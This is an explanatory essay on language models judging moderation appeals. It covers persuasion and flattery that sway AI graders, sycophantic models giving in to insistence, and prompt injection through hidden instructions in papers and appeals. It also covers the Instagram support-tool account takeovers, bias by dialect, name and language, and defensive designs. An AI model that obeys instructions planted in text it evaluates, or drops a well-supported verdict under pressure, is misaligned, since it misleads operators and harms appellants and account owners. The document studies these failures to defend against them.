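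The framing of the evidence had one of the largest effects, changing the probability that a paper received at least a weak recommendation to accept by 13 percentage points on average. Making the vocabulary simpler or more sophisticated made almost no difference. The reviewers also varied a lot. Rewrites in the less favourable direction lowered the scores Claude Sonnet 5 gave by about 0.3 points on average and left GPT-5.5's nearly unchanged.

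The automated checks covered citations, equations and figures but not meaning, so some rewrites may have changed the content too. Emphasis is also hard to classify, because pointing out an important result helps a reader who would otherwise overlook it.

Li and colleagues also tried stricter reviewing instructions, which lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to the rewriting. In an appeals system, a strict prompt could similarly lead to more refusals overall while eloquent appellants kept their advantage over those who write plainly.

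A person appealing can also mislead by choosing which question the model considers. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients and write a legal memo on each case. The clients' stories came from 461 real court cases, but each client gave only their own side's account. Experts based the marking criteria on the courts' findings. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

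In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the relevant facts but handled only 10% of them correctly in the memo. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid his wages without checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy, because the model uses legal knowledge to support a story it hasn't checked.

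An adjudicator usually has more to go on than a lawyer at a first interview, because it also has the rule and the post. But an appeal can still influence what it pays attention to. The man who posted the slur as an insult might write three paragraphs about free speech and six years of good behaviour. A model that answers those paragraphs may never consider the only question that matters, whether he was quoting the word to condemn it.

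### Seven ways to flatter a grader

Persuasion can also work without any argument about the case. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took wrong solutions to mathematical problems and added persuasive sentences unrelated to the mathematics. A model then graded each solution from 0 to 5. The table covers four judges (two Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on six sets of problems, or 24 combinations.

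| Technique | Added content | Combinations with a higher score | Average change where the score rose | Average change, all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer made an effort and trusts the judge to reward it | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A model that values logic will naturally agree | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
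| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge has great expertise | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer worked in difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues average each technique's effect only over the cases where the score rose, which makes all seven techniques seem to work. Across all 24 combinations, claims of majority support and pleas for pity slightly lowered the scores. GPT-4o scored persuasive solutions 0.7% lower on average than the plain versions, so the conclusion that every judge is vulnerable needs some qualification.

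The effects are also small. A 3% increase on a score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point, which would matter only for an appeal close to the threshold. Combinations had larger effects, and pairing consistency with identity raised one Qwen model's scores by up to 10.6%.

The weak effect of appeals to pity agrees with Posner and Saran's finding that most models ignored how sympathetic a defendant was. Arguments from consistency are more worrying, because someone appealing a decision might naturally write "you restored my friend's account for the same thing." That would be a good argument if it were true, since like cases deserve like treatment, but a model that can't look up the friend's case can't verify the claim.

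In a test with one Qwen model, telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effects of consistency and pity but not those of identity and reciprocity. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to make it more persuadable, because the persuasive language carried over into its justification. Among the large commercial models that judged the court cases, more reasoning was associated with slightly lower persuadability, but the association was not significant. Whether reasoning helps may depend on the model's ability.

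The newest of the 14 graders that Hwang and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the models a platform would use today.

### Evidence or insistence

A good adjudicator changes its mind because of new evidence or a better argument, not because someone insists. Many sycophancy tests count every change of position as a failure, but *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) separates justified changes from unjustified ones. The study tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to the replies. Two of its rules are that a model should revise its position when new facts or reasoning justify it, and that it shouldn't abandon a well-supported position because of insistence, distress or status alone.

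In the 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, the models gave in to pressure alone 33% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 14% to 46%. They never broke the rule about updating on evidence, so on this test current models had no trouble accepting a good reason, but they also sometimes gave in without one.

Both results call for some caution. Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which a DeepSeek model had failed, so the 33% rate applies to difficult conversations. Only about one scenario in seven targeted the rule about evidence. A model that follows that rule in a friendly chat can also still overlook a subtle point in an appeal.

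Ninety-four percent of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a platform that accepts one written appeal and gives one verdict would avoid most of this pressure. If the adjudicator needs more information, the platform can collect it and start again with a new prompt that contains everything.

Instructions worked much better here than in the older grading experiments. A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first cut the overall sycophancy failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models also became colder. In separate emotional-support scenarios, Gemini ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices, in 41.8% of conversations, up from 5.5%.

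A third prompt, for both accuracy and warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested with it without making their replies colder, but Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it against their own scoring rules. An appeals system can mostly avoid the trade-off between accuracy and warmth by using the accuracy prompt for the verdict and a separate prompt for the letter to the appellant. The letter should then give the reasons recorded with the verdict, not kinder ones made up afterward.

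Operators can use a test from *Jagged Judges* (2026), which puts content-safety judges under four rising levels of pressure. The challenger first asks the judge to reconsider, then offers a counterargument, then attributes it to an expert with 15 years of experience, and finally claims that three independent reviewers disagree with the judge. The first step adds no reason to change the verdict, so if verdicts change more often after it than between ordinary runs, the judge is sycophantic.

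### The 10,000 appeals again

In the earlier invented example, a model correctly granted 2,550 of 3,000 deserving appeals and wrongly granted 700 of 7,000 undeserving ones. Suppose appellants begin to write much more persuasively, perhaps with the help of a chatbot, and wrongful grants double to 1,400. The model now grants 3,950 appeals, about 35% of them undeserved, up from 22%. Its overall accuracy falls from 88.5% to 81.5%.

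The doubling is an assumption, but not an extreme one for older models. The models Kim and Khashabi tested gave up a right answer 31% of the time in a side-by-side comparison, 45% after a reply that gave reasons and 76% after one that gave none. A strong recent model that reads the whole file in one prompt would probably do better.

Persuasive writing would also help people who deserve to win. But even if it halved the wrongful refusals from 450 to 225, the model's total mistakes would rise from 1,150 to 1,625, because undeserving appeals outnumber deserving ones by more than two to one. The overturn rate would rise from 32.5% to about 42%, even though the platform's first decisions were no worse.

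## What if an appeal lies or is written to steer the machine?

The man who lost his account for posting a slur as an insult could try to win his appeal without a better argument than the football supporter's. He could lie that he was quoting somebody and hope that nobody checks. He could address the model directly and tell it how to decide. Or he could run 50 accounts and have a chatbot write a different appeal for each one he loses. The first tactic relies on what the adjudicator doesn't know, the second on how language models process text, and the third on how little effort writing now takes, so a defence against one may do little against the others.

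### Claims that nobody can check

The man's lie is easy to catch because the post is in the case file and quotes nobody. He would do better to lie about something outside the file, for example by claiming that a hacker wrote the post. A model can judge whether that story is plausible and fits the file, but a careful liar will make sure it does. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, describes a controlled experiment in which AI reviewers favourably assessed generated papers with no real experiments behind them.

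A person who reads only the appeal is not much better than a model at spotting a lie. The Reddit moderators whom Atreja et al. interviewed therefore looked at information that wasn't written for the appeal, such as the account's age and the user's behaviour in other communities. This didn't help when the account was new or the user had deleted its history.

An unverifiable claim can be decent evidence as long as few people know that it works. Suppose hackers wrote the offending post in 50 of 1,000 appeals, and 45 of those 50 owners say so. If a tenth of the other 950 appellants falsely claim the same, about one in three hacking claims is true (45 of 140). Once word spreads and half of the 950 make the claim, only about one in twelve is true (45 of 520). The honest owners' appeals haven't changed, but the adjudicator now has good reason to doubt them. Similarly, one moderator told Atreja et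 al. that people would work out which answers succeeded with an automated system, and that their answers would then be less useful.

Some false statements are honest mistakes. The Manitoba Ombudsman's *Using AI Tools For Your Complaints* describes AI-generated material that cites laws from other provinces or countries. An adjudicator that treated a wrong citation as a sign of dishonesty would punish people for their software's errors. Stiff, polished prose is also a poor sign of dishonesty. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) lists very formal language and a rigid structure among the marks of AI-generated complaints, but notes that AI tools help vulnerable people put a complaint into words.

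### Evidence and instructions in one stream of text

Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when a model follows instructions in text it is supposed to evaluate. David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains the weakness by comparing language models with databases.

A programmer can fix a database command in advance and mark whatever a user types as data, so the database never runs the user's words as a command. A language model has no such division between commands and data. It receives the operator's instructions, the rule, the post and the appeal as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them together. Developers can train a model to give the operator's instructions priority, but this only makes it less likely to follow instructions in the appeal. David C thinks there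 may never be a complete fix.

Even a person would find it hard to define what counts as an instruction. The supporter's appeal ends by asking the adjudicator to read the whole post and restore her account. That request is grammatically a command, but a proper one, and a filter that rejected every appeal containing a command would reject hers. The model should treat the request as a statement of what she wants.

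*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies 18 academic papers posted online whose authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. They had to hide the instructions because people also read papers, but an appellant wouldn't need to if no person will read the appeal.

The machine learning conference ICML later used the same technique to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how each submitted paper contained a hidden request to include two phrases in the review. The conference drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time. The conference caught 795 reviews by 506 people.

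A model has less reason to resist a request to include an odd phrase in a review than an order to change its verdict, because the phrase is harmless. The task also matters, since hidden instructions had no effect when Lin explicitly asked for critical comments. An adjudicator with a precise task and a fixed answer format is therefore probably harder to steer than a chatbot asked to review a paper. But given the 80% figure, an operator can't assume a leading model will ignore instructions in a document. The operator could put similar harmless requests into test appeals and count how often its own model obeys.

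### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, outsiders took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool, apparently without any clever wording. The tool, Meta's High Touch Support, helps people locked out of their accounts and could send them password reset links. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system failed to check that the email address a person gave matched the one on the account, so it sent strangers reset links for accounts they didn't own. The strangers could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

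The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. The true total may be lower, because the real owners may have made some of the password resets. The notices date the breach from April 17, about six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31. MacRumors (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that hackers had known about the weakness since March. According to SecurityWeek, they reportedly took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora. Intruders could have read direct messages and seen dates of birth, but Meta wrote that it didn't know what personal information, if any, they had accessed.

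Whittaker (2026) writes in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that hackers "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot, but Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code. If Meta is right, the hackers didn't have to confuse a language model, and an ordinary web form with the same bug would have failed too, so the case is weak evidence that chatbots are easy to trick.

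The incident is much better evidence about design. In either version of events, the system had the power to hand over a user's account and no working check on who was asking. A working check would have prevented even a chatbot that had been fooled from sending the link to a stranger, and a chatbot without the power to send links could only have given bad advice. Meta regards that power as a selling point, and in March it had advertised its support assistant as able to "take action for you".

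The requests resembled appeals because someone without access to an account wrote to a machine claiming to be entitled to that access. The machine had only that person's side of the story, and nothing from the real owner. But the only question was the person's identity, which software could have checked by comparing two addresses. There was no earlier decision to reconsider and no rule to interpret. The harm was also harder to undo, because an intruder who has read private messages still knows what they said after losing access. If a platform wrongly restores the man's account, it can suspend it again.

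The two kinds of request overlap when a platform bans a hacked account. Meta banned Athenia Rodney's accounts after hackers seized them, and she had to show both that she hadn't broken the rules and that the accounts were hers. A system that accepted the first claim without checking the second could return an account to the hacker.

### Appeals in bulk

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes over matters such as dismissal and wages, estimates that its workload has grown by 70% in three years, partly because of AI tools. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) reports that the commission received 44,039 cases in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year, which was a record. The European Ombudsman (2026) handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54%, and attributes part of the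 increase to AI tools recommending the office to people who need help with the EU administration. Some of these people presumably already had real grievances but didn't know where to take them.

A model can read far more appeals than a team of people can, but more undeserving appeals still mean more wrongful grants. In the earlier invented example, 700 of the model's 3,250 grants were wrongful. If the undeserving appeals triple from 7,000 to 21,000 and the model's accuracy on each kind of appeal stays the same, wrongful grants rise to 2,100, or 45% of all grants.

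One response is to make appealing take more effort, as in the AppealMod experiment. Atreja et al. ran it from April to August 2022 in r/pics, a Reddit picture forum with more than 29 million members. Appeals from about half of the banned users, chosen at random, went straight to the volunteer moderators, as usual. The other users received an automated reply with a link to a form, and moderators saw their appeals only after they had completed the form.

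The form asked users to describe the rule behind the ban in their own words, explain why they had acted as they did and say how they might behave in future. They also had to say which of five comments the forum should allow. The median user who finished took just under five minutes.

| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
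| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Share of those seen that got a reply | 60% | 80% |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read but granted nearly as many. To find out which users gave up on the form, Atreja et al. trained a simple classifier on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. Users with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form.

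The experiment was too small to show that the form didn't harm deserving users. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with the form having eliminated up to half of the successful appeals. A granted appeal also doesn't prove that the ban was wrong. Moderators told Atreja et al. that they were more likely to grant appeals from users who apologised or put effort into explaining themselves, so the form may have partly selected for people who were good at showing regret.

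The effort of appealing filters out weak cases when it exceeds what a weak appeal is worth to the user. Suppose getting back into the forum is worth an hour of a user's time. Someone with a 50% chance of success should be willing to spend up to 30 minutes on an appeal, and someone with a 5% chance only three. A five-minute form would deter only the user with the weak case. If a chatbot cuts the time to one minute, both will appeal.

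The experiment ended about three months before ChatGPT's release. Atreja et al. chose open questions because regret seemed harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box, and they expected the form to stop bots because a person had to fill it in. Neither assumption is safe now that chatbots can write the answers. The form would probably still deter people who write only to insult the moderators, since they have little reason to have a chatbot complete it. But it would be much worse at separating sincere from insincere users who want to return.

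The answers would also be less informative. One moderator told Atreja et al. that a ban could be lifted if the user knew the guidelines and said they were willing to follow them, but a chatbot can write such a statement for anyone.

A platform can instead rely on things a chatbot can't produce on demand. It can allow only one appeal per decision, or give weight to years of ordinary activity on an account. The limit stops repeated attempts from the same account, but it doesn't stop someone with 50 accounts, and it is hard on a user whose only appeal was badly written. Giving weight to an account's history puts new users at a disadvantage.

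### Checks, limits, separation and logs

The best way to deal with a doubtful claim is to check it against a source the appellant can't edit. Login records can show whether an unfamiliar device was using the account when the post appeared. Ordinary software can compare two email addresses, and Meta promised to repair that check before bringing its tool back. But many facts leave no record, such as what the man in the stands shouted at the supporter's brother, or whether a poster was joking. Outside checks can also fail. MacRumors reports that in some of the Instagram cases the system asked for a selfie and attackers used AI to get past it.

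David C recommends assuming that prompt injection will sometimes fool the model, and using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. One simple rule is to give a model no more power than the person whose text it is reading. Under that rule, a model judging an appeal could not reset passwords, change email addresses or open other users' files.

Taken literally, though, the rule would also prevent the model from granting any appeal, because appellants can't restore their own accounts. A dishonest appellant wants to exploit the model's power to grant appeals. An operator can reduce the risk by letting the model restore posts but not accounts, or by having software pause all grants when their number suddenly jumps. Such limits send more cases to people or make honest appellants wait.

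Operators can also mark where the appeal begins and ends, so that the model is more likely to treat it as evidence. David C considers this useful but incomplete, and warns against relying on filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword them. Lin recommends comparing the text that software extracts from a document with the text visible on the page. This can catch hidden instructions but not visible ones.

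A stricter design would use two models. The first would read the appeal and give short answers to fixed questions, such as which exemption the appellant claims. The second would decide from those answers, the rule and the post, without reading the appeal. An instruction in the appeal could still distort the answers, and much of what the appellant wanted to explain might be lost.

Checking logs can uncover what the other measures missed. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine their methods, so their failed attempts can expose them if someone is checking. Meta evidently had records of the resets, because it could count the affected accounts afterwards, but it took about six weeks to discover that the tool was sending links to the wrong addresses. Dishonest appeals would be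 harder to find, because an appeal won with a lie can look the same in the log as one that deserved to succeed, and the person who benefits won't complain.

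## Do some people's appeals fare worse?

Two people with identical cases can write very different appeals, even if neither lies or argues especially well. One may write polished English, while the other writes in a dialect or in a language learned late in life. Both should get the same verdict. Apparently nobody has tested language models for this on real appeals against automated decisions, so the evidence comes from other tasks, such as bank complaints, job applications and peer review.

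### What an appeal reveals about its author

An appellant may state their identity or sign with a name that suggests it. Dialect can suggest race or region, and certain grammatical errors suggest a second-language writer. Some people appeal in a language that makes up little of the model's training data. Vocabulary and polish suggest education, although a chatbot can now supply both.

A form with tick boxes reveals very little about the person appealing. If the football supporter could only tick "I was quoting someone", her appeal would show nothing about her schooling or her English. Her 120 words show that she writes standard English, has a brother and runs a supporters' group, but they also point to the sentence in which she condemned the slur, which a tick box can't do. A form also hides only part of her identity, because the model still reads the post and perhaps her profile.

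### The counterfactual test

A *counterfactual test* compares a model's decisions on two versions of the same appeal that differ only in the author's apparent group or writing style. Suppose an operator takes 1,000 appeals in standard English, rewrites each one with errors typical of a second-language writer, and has two models decide both versions.

| Result for the pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
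| Both versions granted | 310 | 250 |
| Only the standard version granted | 10 | 70 |
| Only the second-language version granted | 0 | 60 |
| Both versions refused | 680 | 620 |
| Grant rate, standard version | 32% | 32% |
| Grant rate, second-language version | 31% | 31% |

If *a* is the number of pairs in which only the standard version wins, *b* the number in which only the other version wins, and *n* the number of pairs, then

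gap = (*a* − *b*) / *n* and flip rate = (*a* + *b*) / *n*.

Both models have a one-percentage-point gap in grant rates, so an audit that reported only those rates would rate them as equally fair. But Model A flipped on 1% of pairs, each time against the second-language writer, which would happen by chance about once in 500 tests. Model B flipped on 13% of pairs, split almost evenly between the two directions, and chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large more than 40% of the time. Model A therefore shows a small but clear bias, while Model B is unstable but shows no clear bias. Some of Model B's verdicts might also have changed on a second reading of the same version, so the operator needs to rerun identical appeals to check.

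Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, found a real case where verdict changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. They had a model rewrite 504 conference papers in English typical of native and of non-native academics, and six other models reviewed both versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the native version for 11.1% of papers and only the non-native version for 10.9%, so its verdict changed for 22% of papers even though the acceptance rates differed by just 0.2 points. Gemini's scores also varied widely when it reviewed the same text repeatedly, so many of those changes are probably noise.

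Flip rates are easy to misread. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. These rates alone don't show which gender fared worse or how many decisions would have changed anyway. A patient's sex can also be medically relevant.

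### Bank complaints in 36 styles

The test closest to a real appeal uses complaints that US consumers sent to a financial regulator. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles that combined age, place, education and social class, and told them to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, the model that returns probabilities, then decided whether the complainant should get nothing, a correction or money.

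Complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated and better-off people did slightly better. Across the 1,000 complaints reserved for the final test, the largest gap in the share awarded money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles judged by GPT-4o-mini. In a pool of 3,000 complaints, the same model's gap between high and low social class was 0.84 points, or about eight people in 1,000. Because the model rarely awarded money, this meant the lower-class styles received it 8.3% less often than the higher-class styles.

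Wording mattered more for individuals than these averages suggest. When the same complaint was written in two styles, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money 3.8% of the time, GPT-5-mini 6.3% and Jev about 3%. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases, and a lottery with the same number of awards would have given the two versions different results about 16% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's decisions were much more consistent than a lottery, but for about one complaint in seven, at least one of the 36 styles got a different result from the others.

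Facts still mattered far more than style. Whether the customer had documented a bank error or made the mistake themselves changed the outcome at least 49 times as much as any difference in style did. The models could also treat groups differently without identifying them. When asked about the writers, GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of the texts "young" and 92% "college", yet its decisions varied with style.

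Language models produced the writing styles, which may be caricatures. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of them as changing a fact that could matter, but excluding the flagged rewrites left the results much the same. Priest didn't test race, gender, dialect or second-language English. Nobody knows which of the decisions were correct.

### The audit of reclaimed slurs

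The author's identity should sometimes affect the verdict, most clearly with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose*, the November 2026 audit, tested whether models can recognise reclaimed uses in 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and a majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

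The audit covered four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and an older baseline, Perspective API. Their agreement with the community was poor (overall kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). It was highest for the b-word. For the f-word it was low, above chance for some model families and below chance for others. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, which is reclaimed within Black communities. Every system did worse than chance on it except Llama 3, which reached 0.04.

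Models built for moderation did not do consistently better or worse than other models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. LlamaGuard 3 mostly assigned reclaimed and hostile posts to the same category, hate. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

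Those definitions improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat. Models also started using words from the definitions to justify both verdicts. An explanation that cites an exemption is therefore weak evidence that the model understood it.

ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input, so the researchers added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the model mostly became more lenient. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. A platform that made this change for appeals should expect fewer wrongful refusals but also more wrongful grants.

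The audit may understate how well the models would judge appeals. The community members assumed that each author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to assume this. The prompt with definitions did, which could explain part of the improvement. An appellant can supply the missing fact by writing that she is Black and was joking with a friend. The audit included no appeals, so it doesn't show whether this would help, and a platform usually can't verify such a statement. The sample is also small, and the models are much less capable than current ones.

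### Dialect

Studies of dialect find bias more consistently than studies of names do, but they mostly measure associations, not decisions. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten open models 260 statements in four varieties of English and measured how likely each model was to use positive or negative adjectives to describe the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

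All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst. Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, drew more favorable adjectives than standard American English for tenants but less favorable ones in the more personal roles. The models therefore responded to a dialect's prestige as well as the speaker's apparent origin.

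These results are a reason to test whether dialect speakers would lose appeals. They don't show that this would happen, because a model can assign a higher probability to "risky" and still apply a rule correctly. Abdullah and Orji also describe a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans fairly favourably when the prompt named their race, but not when only the dialect suggested it. An audit that changes only names or stated identities could miss this kind of bias.

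The format of the task also affects bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found stronger bias when a model saw tweets in two dialects together, and also when the prompt labelled the dialects. Asking a model to rank a queue of appeals involves this kind of comparison, which a platform avoids if it decides appeals one at a time.

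Dialect can also work in a user's favour. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small models to complete sentences on sensitive topics. The models declined more often when the user stated that he was Black, and almost never when the instruction was in African American English. Declining to write a sentence is very different from refusing an appeal, so the effects may not run in the same direction for appeals, but the result shows that a stated identity and a dialect can have opposite effects.

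### Names and stated identities

The newest evidence on names is fairly reassuring. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, using names that suggested different races and genders. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for candidates with Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any name did.

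Models can recognise an obvious bias test, which makes their results on it harder to trust. When the same application appeared under four names suggesting different races, the models always ranked all four equally, and 89% of the time they later described the task as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised comparisons, in which the applications also differed in quality. These comparisons ruled out a penalty as large as earlier research had reported, but only for hiring.

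*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) used written requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, which resemble appeals for clemency. When fourteen models rated the requests one at a time on a five-point scale, they scored those with Black names 0.09 points higher than those with White names. When they ranked requests together, they placed those with Asian names 0.067 positions lower than those with White names. Most models split $10,000 equally among otherwise identical requests, but when the stories also differed, the average racial gap was $121.

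The reason for the hardship mattered much more than the name. People with a stigmatised problem, such as heavy drinking, received $795 more on average if they said they were dealing with it. A platform that allows clemency might want this difference, but it favours people who know what to disclose.

Other results point to small gaps or gaps in favour of disadvantaged groups, but not in every setting. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured younger, female and African American people when demographics were stated outright. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found systematic bias, especially bias based on religious appearance, when an incident's severity was ambiguous. The bias largely disappeared when the severity was clear. Ambiguous cases are probably common among appeals,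 so an audit should report them separately.

The human standard for comparison is low. Abdullah and Orji cite a recent experiment in Toronto in which Black applicants for housing received positive responses nearly 12 percentage points less often than White applicants. Renting and moderation are different tasks, and moderators may be fairer than landlords. But in their responses to names alone, current models look less biased than people often are.

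### Second-language English

Reviewers in the conference-paper experiment preferred confident writing but showed no consistent preference for native English. The table shows the share of papers for which each model accepted only one version.

| Reviewer | Only native | Only non-native | Only confident | Only hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 8.5% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
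| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.1% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 10.1% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe the flips between native and non-native versions as largely balanced, but GPT-5.5's favored the native version. It accepted only the native version of about 31 papers and only the non-native version of about 15. An imbalance this large would occur by chance roughly 3% of the time. One such result among six models isn't strong evidence, but it is worth testing again.

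The preference for confidence could hurt appellants who hedge because they are unsure of the language or the rules. But the hedged papers contained about nine times as many hedges as the originals, and hedging can change what a text claims. A reader should treat "he shouted a slur" as a stronger claim than "he may have shouted a slur".

The rewritten papers also had no grammatical errors, unlike many real appeals written in a second language. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated learners' emails lower than native speakers' rewrites of the same emails. Human raters showed a similar pattern. By contrast, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites an experiment in which a version of GPT-3.5 marked English essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers more leniently than people did.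 Raters in both experiments judged the writing or the writer, not the merits of a case as an adjudicator should.

### Appeals in other languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had models score the same chatbot answers in 23 languages. Answers in languages with less training text tended to get higher scores. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom.

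The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale, which matters a great deal when a system uses a pass mark. With the same pass mark for every language, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points for specialised scoring models and by 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini. Models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but this explained only part of the difference.

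If the pattern holds for appeals, people writing in Hindi would win more often whether or not they deserved to. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that LLM judges were more accurate in European languages than in African ones, and that most of them preferred an English answer to one in another language. So a model could grant too many appeals in a language it reads badly and still reject some of the strongest ones.

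In *Lost in Translation*, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) trace the weakness to training data. Some languages have little digital text, and much of it is badly translated or comes from narrow sources such as religious works. Models can then carry over associations from English. For example, a dove suggests peace in English, but the Basque word for dove can be an insult. Models have improved a lot since 2023, although Meta's employees still complain of missed nuance in languages other than English.

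### Appeals polished by a chatbot

Models seem to favour text that models wrote. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

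The models showed no clear preference for their own writing over other models' writing. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Any good chatbot might therefore help an appellant, whichever model the platform uses. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models screening résumés preferred the ones they had written to equivalent human-written ones, even after controlling for quality.

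Choosing between two descriptions is different from deciding whether a post broke a rule, so the effect on appeals may be much smaller. How it affects fairness depends on who uses chatbots. They could help second-language writers and people with little schooling catch up, but people who can't or won't use them could fall further behind. Giving every appellant the same writing help would reduce the difference.

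### Removing cues, rewriting and monitoring

Hiding names is easy and probably harmless, but it would achieve little if current models mostly ignore them. Removing every reference to identity could do damage. If a gay man appeals a decision about his use of a reclaimed slur, his statement that he is gay may be the most important fact in the case. An operator could hide the profile name and photo, keep what appellants say about themselves, and tell the model when the rule makes identity relevant.

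Rewriting every appeal in one plain style removes more cues. Priest tried this on 500 complaints, and GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps shrank by 94% and 87%, while the model remained just as sensitive to the facts. But it reversed Jev's age and education gaps, and neither model's decisions became clearly more stable. Checkers flagged a material factual change in 6.5% of the rewritten texts they examined. The rewrites were also less emotional, which could hide signs that a person is vulnerable. An operator that uses this method should keep the original appeal and never rewrite the disputed post, because its exact words are the evidence.

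Translating every appeal into English would put them on the same scale but could introduce translation errors. If each language has its own pass mark, the system can apply the wrong one when it misidentifies the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, language-detection software labelled 44% of the mixed texts as English. The system then applied the lower English pass mark to them, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

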